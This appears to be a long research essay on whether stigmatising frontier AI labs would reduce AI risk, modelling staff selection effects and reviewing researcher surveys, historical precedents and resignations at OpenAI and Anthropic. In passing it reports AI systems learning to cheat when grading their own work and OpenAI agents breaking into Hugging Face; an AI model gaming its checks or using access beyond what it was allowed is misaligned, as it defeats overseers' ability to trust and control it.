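The two surveys are compatible because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how unsure they are. That seems fair, but their own question misses anyone who takes extinction seriously while worrying more about something else.

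The slowdown the invented lab needs to break even depends heavily on which survey is the better guide. Suppose that only 7% of its staff are concerned, roughly the share who named existential risk or control as their main worry, and that applicants are again a third as likely to be concerned as the existing staff. With e at 0.5, a slowdown of a little over 1% is then enough, because the campaign has so few concerned people to drive out. If half the staff are concerned, the lab has to slow down by almost 10%. This is awkward for campaigners who point out that most AI researchers fear a catastrophe, because the more researchers who do, the larger the slowdown a campaign of stigma needs to break even.

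We can't learn much about frontier labs from either survey. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Alexander describes the AI Impacts respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Only 7.6% of the people O'Donovan's team invited started the questionnaire, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

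Both surveys are also old. Tech Brew (2025) noted that O'Donovan's team asked their questions before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even then, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as fast as possible, while 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys' questions differ too much to show a trend, but researchers are unlikely to have become less worried since 2024.

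The best evidence from inside the labs is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July 2026. Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200 signatories. They see a real risk that AI capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories is a rough minimum for the number of worried people at the labs, since some who agreed presumably preferred not to sign.

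The letter is weaker evidence of how many would make a real sacrifice. Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, signed it, and so did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. An engineer doesn't risk much by signing a cautious letter that her own chief scientist has signed. The letter also stresses that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Someone who believes that could be very frightened and still see no point in resigning.

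Some lab staff may be more frightened than they admit in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press, and that he hears the same people express fear. This is one person's account, though his job put him in a good position to hear them.

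None of these sources counts the people who would give something up, which is what s is supposed to measure. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, makes the same criticism of earlier surveys, which record what researchers believe but not when they would make a personal sacrifice. It suggests a survey that would record this, followed by a pledge to walk out together once an agreed condition is met. Funders could pay for the survey whatever they think of the walkout. The survey would be most useful if it asked specifically about public condemnation, because that might not move even researchers who would resign over a reckless release.

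It should also ask what they are worried about. A researcher who fears misinformation or mass unemployment may also be ready to make sacrifices, but she will respond to different accusations. Condemning the labs for destroying jobs may drive out the researchers who would have argued for a slower release to protect workers, while hardly affecting those who worry about losing control of AI.

### Who fills the empty posts

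A single lab can usually refill ordinary posts by hiring researchers from its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't. For a campaign against every frontier lab, it makes more sense to treat the hypothetical 1,000 researchers as the whole industry and ask how fast new people enter it. They enter more slowly than any one company's hiring figures suggest.

The walkout proposal takes advantage of this. Its provisional list of labs includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and if people left all of them at once, the labs would find it hard to recruit from each other. It is also a gamble, because a walkout by concerned researchers is the most extreme form of the selection effect. If all 300 concerned researchers left the invented lab and nobody else did, the risk would fall from 0.85 to 0.70 as long as their posts stayed empty. If the lab refilled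 them all from a pool in which 10% were concerned, and got back to full speed, the risk would rise to almost 0.99. Anyone organising a walkout therefore needs a good estimate of how long the labs would take to recover.

A few senior researchers are almost impossible to replace, and losing one slows a lab by far more than one person's share of the headcount. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that some of these people are worried. A campaign that persuaded them to leave would slow research the most, but it would also remove the people with the most power to make it safer.

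The other unknown is how concerned the replacements would be. The example's figure of 10% assumes that applicants are much less concerned than existing staff, which could be too pessimistic. Alexander argues that experts with no connection to the big companies are just as worried as those inside. If 30% of applicants were concerned, the lab's concerned share would be 22.7% instead of 19.6%, and the break-even slowdown would fall from about 6% to about 4%. However, stigma also affects who applies. A campaign would put off worried academics in particular, so their views are better evidence about the pool of possible replacements than about the people who would actually take the jobs.

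Over several years, a change in who applies matters more than resignations. Suppose stigma keeps the concerned share of applicants at 10%, and the lab replaces 15% of its staff each year through ordinary turnover. After five years, the concerned share of its staff will have fallen from 19.6% to about 14%, without anyone else resigning on principle. Campaigners and journalists will find this hard to see, because hardly anyone announces a decision not to apply for a job.

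### When AI does the research

With e above zero, stigma can lower the risk only if a lab with fewer people does less research. AI is making research less dependent on staff numbers. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), developers now use AI agents extensively for machine-learning engineering, for the low-level code that runs on AI chips and for discovering new algorithms. Conventional research needs more human effort as the problems get harder. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same, could remove that need.

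*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, repeats a scale that Anthropic uses to describe the automation of AI development. The scale begins before 2023, when people wrote all the code, and ends with agents that design and train their own successors. Anthropic places current work just before the last stage, with agents that hand out work to other agents. Conitzer notes that companies are starting to pursue the last stage even though many of the people involved have doubts about it.

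Suppose that only half of the invented lab's speed depends on how many researchers it has. Losing 155 people then slows it by about 8% instead of 15.5%. If the posts stay empty and e is 0.5, the risk still falls, from 0.85 to about 0.82. But if only a quarter of the lab's speed depends on headcount, it slows by about 4% and the risk rises to about 0.86. The campaign does more harm than good once that share drops below roughly a third, even if the lab never replaces the people who left.

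Automation could also change e, in a direction that is hard to predict. The remaining staff may become more powerful, because each directs work that used to take a whole team. They may also be badly needed as checkers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes automated researchers that write fluent papers with claims that are hard to audit, and systems that learn to cheat when they grade their own work. A concerned researcher who decides which of those results to trust could have more influence than she had as one of a thousand people writing code. If e rose to 0.9, the campaign would lower the risk only if more than three-fifths of the lab's speed depended on headcount.

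On the other hand, researchers have had influence partly because their employers couldn't manage without them. Managers who can hand a project to agents have less reason to listen to an employee who threatens to resign. If this reduces e to zero, the selection objection no longer applies, but there is also little point in condemning the staff, since neither their number nor their views would have much effect on what the lab did. Campaigners would have to target the lab's money and computing power, or turn to the law.

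AI agents don't feel ashamed or resign, but how careful they are depends largely on how people train them. If the concerned staff leave, those who remain could pass their carelessness on to the agents that take over their work.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a campaign that works by reducing the labs' staff will slow research less each year, while the labs may come to depend more on the judgement of the few people who still oversee the work. Someone who favours stigma because it would leave the labs short of people therefore has reason to start now and to stop once the labs no longer need them.

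## Evidence from other condemned fields and industries

We assumed that the invented lab would lose its concerned researchers. Evidence about real people shows whether the scrupulous ones avoid condemned work, and what happens when others do it instead. Whether condemnation reduces the amount of such work is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from the history of fields such as biological weapons, human cloning and nuclear power.

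### Who takes immoral work

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, ran small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory. They first had 240 participants play a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, possibly at the expense of another player and a UNICEF malaria fund. They classed the 66 who lied for gain as less scrupulous. Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs advising a stranger. The job was to give honest advice in some markets and, in others, to recommend the one option out of ten that earned the stranger nothing and took money from the malaria fund. Everyone in a market could see each participant's photograph and whether that person had worked.

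Almost everybody offered to do the honest work. When the work was dishonest, the less scrupulous participants offered 91% of the time and the more scrupulous 62%. About 21.5% of the more scrupulous group never offered, compared with 4.3% of the less scrupulous. That is a fivefold difference. In the invented lab, concerned researchers were eight times as likely to leave as their colleagues, which looks a little high by comparison but not absurd. About a quarter less work got done in the dishonest markets, and each job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more than honest work, for which pay settled near 2.90 francs.

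Those who refused may have wanted to prevent harm, since an unfilled job meant one less piece of bad advice. Schneider and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 354 new participants, in which computerised workers took any job that people turned down. The harmful job was to spread misinformation about gun violence and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Workers could give up 0.20 francs of their own to move a third less. A scrupulous person who cared only about the outcome should have taken the job and given up the 0.20 francs. Most scrupulous participants did offer to work, but they held back a fifth of the time. Less scrupulous participants almost never held back, and the share of rounds in which they got work was 21.5 percentage points higher. One participant, in a position like that of Williams's chemist, George,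 gave up substantial earnings and left, knowing that this would make no difference to the donations.

The evidence on how people behaved once they had a job is less convenient for both sides. Across the harmful jobs and similar charitable ones, scrupulous workers chose the costly, kinder option 40% of the time and the others 16%, so it does matter who gets the job. But people in the harmful jobs chose it about 34% of the time, twice as often as people in the charitable jobs. Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that better-paid people could more easily afford to be kind, or that people were making up for having taken the job. When they allowed for pay, the gap shrank to 10 points and could have been due to chance. Well-paid lab staff might also feel more able to act on their scruples, although an argument with management can cost them far more than the 20 centimes at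 stake in the study.

Only about 12% of the participants in the second experiment thought it ethical to move money from the gun-safety charity to the gun lobby. AI researchers are more divided about their own work, and an engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary can be honest and still ignore the critics. The experiments are good evidence that people with scruples avoid work they believe is wrong, but they didn't test whether people who think some work is dangerous leave it to people who don't.

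### Pay in tobacco, arms and oil

If scrupulous people avoid an industry, it should have to pay higher wages. Schneider and colleagues asked 303 Swiss residents to rate industries for immorality and compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than average paid otherwise similar workers about 9% more. With other raters and another choice of industries, the figure ranged from 7% to 15%. Industries differ in many ways besides reputation, so some of this gap may have other causes.

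The American evidence on executives is more detailed. *Social stigma and executive compensation* (Novak and Bilinski, 2018) found that tobacco, gambling and alcohol companies paid their executives about $279,000 a year extra, or 24% of average executive pay. The premium was largest in tobacco. It also rose at arms companies after a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, which is hard to explain unless public disapproval matters. Executives who left the tobacco, gambling and alcohol companies had 68% lower odds of finding another job within five years. However, *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors* (Osiichuk, 2022) looked for the same effects at public companies in 21 European Union countries and found neither extra pay nor damaged careers. This may be because Europeans are more relaxed about drinking, smoking and gambling, which would leave little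 stigma to measure.

Chen, Shen and Wang (2023), in *The price of reputation*, also found that managers in these three industries were paid more, and that their pay rose faster with company performance than managers' pay did elsewhere. Stigma would have an unwelcome side effect in AI if it led labs to offer more pay that depends on results, because the people who stayed would have more reason to hurry.

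People in AI like the comparison with fossil fuels best, but the evidence from that industry is mixed. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), which used records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017, found that people in the greenest sectors earned about 5 to 10% less than similar people in the same occupation elsewhere. Those sectors still attracted workers with better education and higher scores on military enlistment tests. This suggests that dirty industries get less able staff even though they pay more. But *A green wage premium?* (Godøy and Isaksen) found that green firms also pay more than ordinary ones, apparently because profitable firms share their revenue with staff. High-carbon firms pay a premium about twice as large, and profit could explain part of that too.

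Reports on recruitment also conflict. In 2022 the Financial Times published *Stigma is costing oil and gas majors their staff*. But IEMA's *Renewable energy firms facing talent exodus to fossil fuel sector* cites a recruitment firm's survey, conducted after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices, in which 51% of renewable-energy workers said they would move to oil and gas. Their main complaint was pay.

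Together, these studies suggest that stigma adds between nothing and about 15% to what an employer pays ordinary workers, and up to about a quarter to what it pays executives. Average pay at OpenAI's London office doubled in a year for reasons other than stigma. A lab that can afford that increase can also afford the extra pay that stigma would require, so stigma on the scale of tobacco's would probably change who works at the labs more than how much the labs get done.

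### Did condemnation stop the work?

Miller's own example is behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences in behaviour. He says activists slowed it by frightening off students, cutting off government funding and keeping the work out of leading journals. In 1992 the American National Institutes of Health withdrew its funding from a conference on genetics and crime after protests, and the conference took place three years late. But the field grew quickly once reading DNA became cheap. In 2018 *Nature Genetics* published a study of genes and years of schooling that covered 1.1 million people, and companies now sell genetic screening of embryos. The research was legal, so stigma was the main restraint, and it delayed the field without stopping it.

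Geoengineering is a better example for Miller. It means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. As AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out, it isn't explicitly illegal, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even the research. In 2024 Harvard abandoned a balloon experiment after years of protest. But nobody can charge everyone who would benefit from a cooler planet, so the researchers depended on grants and goodwill. In 2025 a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million for similar work, the sort of replacement that opponents of stigma would expect.

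Gain-of-function research makes viruses more transmissible or deadly to study them. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this work, and the pause lasted a year. The American government stopped funding gain-of-function work on flu and two coronaviruses in 2014, resumed in 2017 with a new review process, and restricted funding again in 2025. Critics within science began the push for restraint, but the government's control of funding had the most effect. Private laboratories had little profit motive to continue the research.

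Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby exists, although Dolly the sheep was born in 1996 and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The idea of human cloning met revulsion almost at once, and laws soon followed, including a British ban in 2001. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet no cloned babies have appeared there either, so law can't be the whole explanation. Stigma can't be either, because human cloning would be dangerous and few people need it. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, a failure rate that would be horrifying in people, and most infertile couples have safer options. Because demand is so low, the taboo has never been tested against a serious industry.

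Nuclear power is a harder test because it had both profit and governments behind it. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany decided to phase it out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. AI Impacts estimates that countries that held back lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, and attributes the restraint to political decisions. Public fear mattered because it produced those decisions. High building costs also put off investors in countries that never banned reactors. Meanwhile, France kept its reactors and China built many new ones.

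Biological weapons had a terrible reputation long before President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, which is the objection that someone worse will do it, applied to a country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Stigma helped make both treaties possible, as did the fact that countries with nuclear weapons had little military need for germs or gas. But stigma could do little about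 a secret state laboratory whose staff never met a critic.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an encouraging precedent from biology, the guidelines that prohibited especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have spliced together), such as cloning toxin genes. It argues that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", so putting dangerous AI research outside accepted norms would deter many of them. This seems right, but the DNA rules were narrow. Biologists could still do nearly everything else, and genetic engineering became a large industry. Staff at a frontier lab would have to give up far more if most of the lab's work were banned.

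### Google and Project Maven

The closest precedent comes from an AI company. In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). Within three months Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had reportedly told employees that Google would not renew the contract because the backlash had been bad for the company. Google then published principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

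Work on Project Maven continued without Google. Other large technology companies had originally wanted the contract too (The Intercept, 2019). By December 2019, Palantir, a data company with many police and military customers, had reportedly joined the project (The Next Web, 2019). Its co-founder Peter Thiel had described Google's withdrawal as close to treason. Microsoft took on related contracts worth $30 million from 2019 and Amazon another $20 million from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir won a further $91.2 million contract in September 2020, and the Pentagon later certified it as the only possible supplier of the Maven targeting tool (Poulson, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*).

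Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google dropped its weapons pledge seven years later, in February 2025. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to the contract, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but lawyers told Nolan that Google could not enforce this. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. About a thousand employees signed a letter against the deal, and management replied that it "proudly" works with the military.

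Again, some staff resigned. A Google director left over the military contracts, Collins reported in June in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026). So did Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori said she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). The departures brought Google more scrutiny, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026), but did not change its policy.

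Campaigners sometimes cite the Maven protest as a victory, while opponents of stigma cite it as proof that protest merely hands work to worse people. Both have a case. The staff changed their employer's policy for about seven years, which is more than most protests achieve. But they hardly delayed the Pentagon, and the company that gained most from the protest did not sympathise with it.

A selection effect is unlikely to explain Google's later reversal, though, because a dozen resignations can't have changed the character of a company with tens of thousands of employees. An engineer who quit over Maven gave Nolan better explanations: layoffs had weakened the staff's position, managers thought AI might replace engineers, and Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. By 2026 several of Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms.

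### How far AI resembles these cases

| Field | What restrained it most | Money for those doing the work | Interest from governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour genetics | Stigma | Little at first | Low |
| Geoengineering | Stigma | Little so far | Low |
| Gain-of-function research | Loss of public funding | Little | Moderate |
| Human cloning | Taboo, law and poor results | Little | Low |
| Nuclear power | Law and cost, after public alarm | A lot | High |
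| Biological weapons | Treaty and limited military use | Little | High, sometimes in secret |
| Google's part in Maven | Staff protest | Small for Google | Very high |
| Frontier AI | Little so far | Enormous | Very high |

AI differs from these fields most obviously in profit. Hardly anybody could get rich in the fields that stigma restrained without much help from the law. Nuclear power could make money, but slowly. One reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* remarked that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so legislators will find it harder to build support for restraint. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likens limiting AI to limiting nuclear and biological weapons in the danger involved, and to environmental protection in the income that countries would have to give up.

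The number of competitors is more encouraging for campaigners. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, whereas a few people with modest equipment can attempt cloning or virus research. Training requires huge numbers of specialised chips from a complex and concentrated supply chain, so governments could monitor these companies more easily than they could a Soviet germ laboratory. The 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence relies on this, but warns that better algorithms might one day let people train dangerous systems on a few chips.

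With so few serious competitors, it also matters whether a country that holds back loses its lead. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts notes that those vaccines worked less well, because the best medical research was still in the West. A careful country can therefore keep its lead for a while, but its margin is smaller in AI if its rivals are only months behind.

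The strongest reason not to rely on stigma is that the state wants AI. By May 2026, eight companies, including Google, had agreements to provide AI on classified American networks. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Even if a researcher's resignation persuades a lab to change course, the government is a customer that can punish the lab for doing so.

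Behaviour genetics and cloning are therefore poor guides to what stigma would do to AI, though geoengineering may become a better one as private money arrives. Maven is a much better guide to what staff can achieve, because it involved the same kind of employees and, in part, the same company. Nuclear power is the best precedent for restraining an industry with money and government support. But fear of reactors worked largely through votes and laws, two of the turning points came only after a disaster, and the countries that weren't persuaded kept building reactors.

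## What happened at AI labs when safety-minded staff left

Since 2020, staff who fear AI have been leaving frontier labs, mostly without anyone shaming them into it. Their departures are natural experiments, because they allow a before-and-after comparison that no researcher arranged. The comparison is rough because the labs were changing in many other ways at the time, and nobody knows what would have happened if the same people had stayed.

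### The split that created Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

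OpenAI lost much more than safety researchers to Anthropic. Those who moved included the engineer who had led the building of GPT-3, people who had worked out how models improve with more data and computing power, the head of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and the policy director. But nobody on OpenAI's seven-person alignment team joined them. The team's leader, Christiano, left separately, and four members were still at OpenAI more than a year later.

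At first, OpenAI replaced the safety-minded staff who left with others who cared about safety, contrary to the selection effect that opponents of stigma fear. Jan Leike came to lead the alignment team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance and later became one of the company's best-known critics, joined in 2022. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. So OpenAI could still recruit people who were frightened of AI two years after the split, though it might have found this harder if a campaign had stigmatised the company in the meantime.

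OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022, and the split gave the industry another frontier lab. In terms of the earlier formula, OpenAI may have slowed for a while, but the industry almost certainly sped up. Anthropic's defence is that it also made labs compete on safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially.

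### OpenAI in 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it could not trust him to be candid. He soon returned, and the board members most concerned with safety lost their seats. Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Both resigned the following May, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised.

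The best estimate of the total loss comes from Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. Those who left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". If his figures are right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group within months, slightly more than the 40% of concerned researchers who left the invented lab. However, Kokotajlo is a critic of OpenAI, and his figures exclude staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

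It is hard to say how the departures affected OpenAI, because most of these people left after concluding that the company had already changed. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) treats the resignations as a symptom of that change. He reasons that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about safety, so the only good reason to leave was that it had stopped supporting safety work. He rejects the possibility that the leavers were merely defending an obsolete department, because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious capabilities jobs. That is good evidence that they were sincere, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had stopped supporting safety work, since Leike might have decided that he could do more at a rival.

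He joined Anthropic before the end of the month, in what Lazzaro describes as almost the same job. OpenAI had lost a concerned researcher, but he was still working in the industry. Lazzaro took the move as a sign that a lab's safety record might help it recruit. Many of the people driven out by a campaign against one lab would probably also join whichever competitor had the better reputation.

Kokotajlo said it had become harder for researchers at OpenAI to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had more influence over what was appropriate to publish. He also warned of groupthink, because the majority in a company decides what counts as a reasonable opinion there. This supports the idea that concerned staff influence their colleagues through everyday contact, and a list of safety projects would not show the loss of that influence. Some of the remaining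 researchers continued similar work on other teams. OpenAI also created a new safety and security committee, appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who specialises in AI security, to its board, and said it was proud of its record.

Leaving also freed people to criticise the company. That August, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's complaints about the bill did not seem to be in good faith. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI but regretted not leaving sooner.

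### Benton and Coxon leave Anthropic

Until 2026, most of the public resignations were at OpenAI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that drew about a million views on X. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, and Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September.

Benton went to METR to assess AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier lab to spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain the labs while outsiders can't see what is happening in them. He wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are improving, report accidents and near-misses, and let independent assessors check their safety plans. Anthropic lost a concerned researcher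 when he left, but he went on doing safety work, so the public still benefits from his expertise.

He also writes that many of the colleagues he left behind are terrified of what they are building but believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places. The older chemist makes the same argument to George in Williams's story. This belief seems to keep many frightened people in their jobs, and a campaign of condemnation would have to overcome it.

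Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, so he was the kind of researcher campaigners want to leave. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and said he was quitting the industry. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's had, but felt they must get there first because nobody else would be responsible. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that he did not call it fake. A software blogger, paddo (2026), says in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon joined Anthropic from OpenAI in July, which would mean he was there for about two months at most.

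Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Two senior Anthropic employees backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote in one post that Coxon was correct and that the risk of extinction was above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said on CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

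paddo thinks the post spread because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to the timing. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, AI had just produced a striking mathematical result, and people outside the industry were starting to pay attention. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert, who thinks complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, nevertheless believes that Coxon was sincere and that nobody expected the post to travel so far.

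Both explanations are plausible. Sharma's resignation doesn't help decide between them, because it came before the summer's incidents and also lacked that sort of public support from colleagues. If paddo is even partly right, Coxon's warning depended on people who had stayed. The public couldn't easily check what a former employee said about his colleagues' private fears, but Hubinger could confirm it from inside. If stigma had already driven Hubinger out, Coxon would have had one fewer senior insider to back him up.

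The political effects are harder to trace. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing together Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, senators with very different views on AI, behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create a catastrophic risk. But the article appeared four days after he resigned, and senators rarely agree on a bill that quickly, so they had probably started earlier. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development, according to paddo. Coxon very likely drew more attention to these efforts, but there is little evidence that he caused them.

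Little changed at the labs. Coxon had written that the situation might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon, but he had written in an essay published the day before that pacing development does not mean halting training. Both companies had already taken steps to pause some training while they investigated what their agents had done. Nolan attributes this partly to mounting concern, including the July letter from lab staff. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The limited evidence available suggests that the letter from staff who stayed did at least as much to slow the labs as the widely reported resignation.

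### Did stigma make them leave?

None of these people said outsiders had shamed them into resigning. Leike complained about computing power and priorities. Kokotajlo had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, Benton wanted outsiders to be able to check the labs, and Coxon thought both his employers were behaving recklessly. The public statement calling Anthropic unsafe came in November 2026, too late to have influenced any of them.

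The leavers' explanations aren't conclusive. Someone who resigns because friends disapprove may give a nobler reason, and people's own judgement depends heavily on arguments they hear from others. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that engineers might avoid reckless companies for fear of being blamed later, but named nobody who had done so. People who were put off applying don't write resignation posts. Still, the leavers' stated reasons are specific and mostly concern what they saw at work, so personal judgement looks like the main reason they left.

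These cases are therefore a poor guide to how many people stigma would drive out, but they are more useful for showing the different things concerned researchers do after leaving. Anthropic's founders built a competitor, Leike joined it, Benton became an independent assessor and Coxon became a campaigner. In the example of the invented lab, people who left were assumed to have no further influence. If they inform the public or inspect the labs, the selection effect does less damage than the example suggests, but it could do more if they start another frontier lab.

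These departures also show that labs lose concerned staff without encouragement from campaigners. Condemnation would add to the losses that already happen when a company disappoints people who joined it for its principles.

### How Anthropic grew past 5,000 staff

A lab's concerned share can also fall when hardly anyone leaves. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that the company grew from 617 people in 2023 to 4,747 in June 2026, and Nolan puts it above 5,000 by November. On Revelio Labs' figures, at least 87% of the June workforce had arrived since the 2023 count. Suppose that all 617 people in 2023 were concerned, that none left, and that 30% of the newcomers were concerned too. The concerned share would have fallen from 100% to 39%, a much steeper drop than the campaign caused in the invented lab. But many newcomers work in sales or other business jobs, so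 the change among researchers may be smaller.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Fast hiring alone could produce that figure, so it doesn't show that people are quick to leave. It does mean that roughly half the staff joined in 2026, when Anthropic was already rich and famous.

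Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who worked there in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. Fore reports that the company's stock market debut has since made hundreds of its people millionaires. Someone who applies now may care just as much about safety, but the job would also attract many people who don't.

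Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, said that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Five anonymous sources can't establish how 5,000 people at the company think, and a spokesperson would be expected to reject their criticism.

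One policy change fits the complaints. In February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment it had made on its own under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to the power of its models. Benton still worked there and Coxon had not yet arrived, so their resignations can't explain the decision. Competition could have led to it even if Anthropic's staff had stayed the same.

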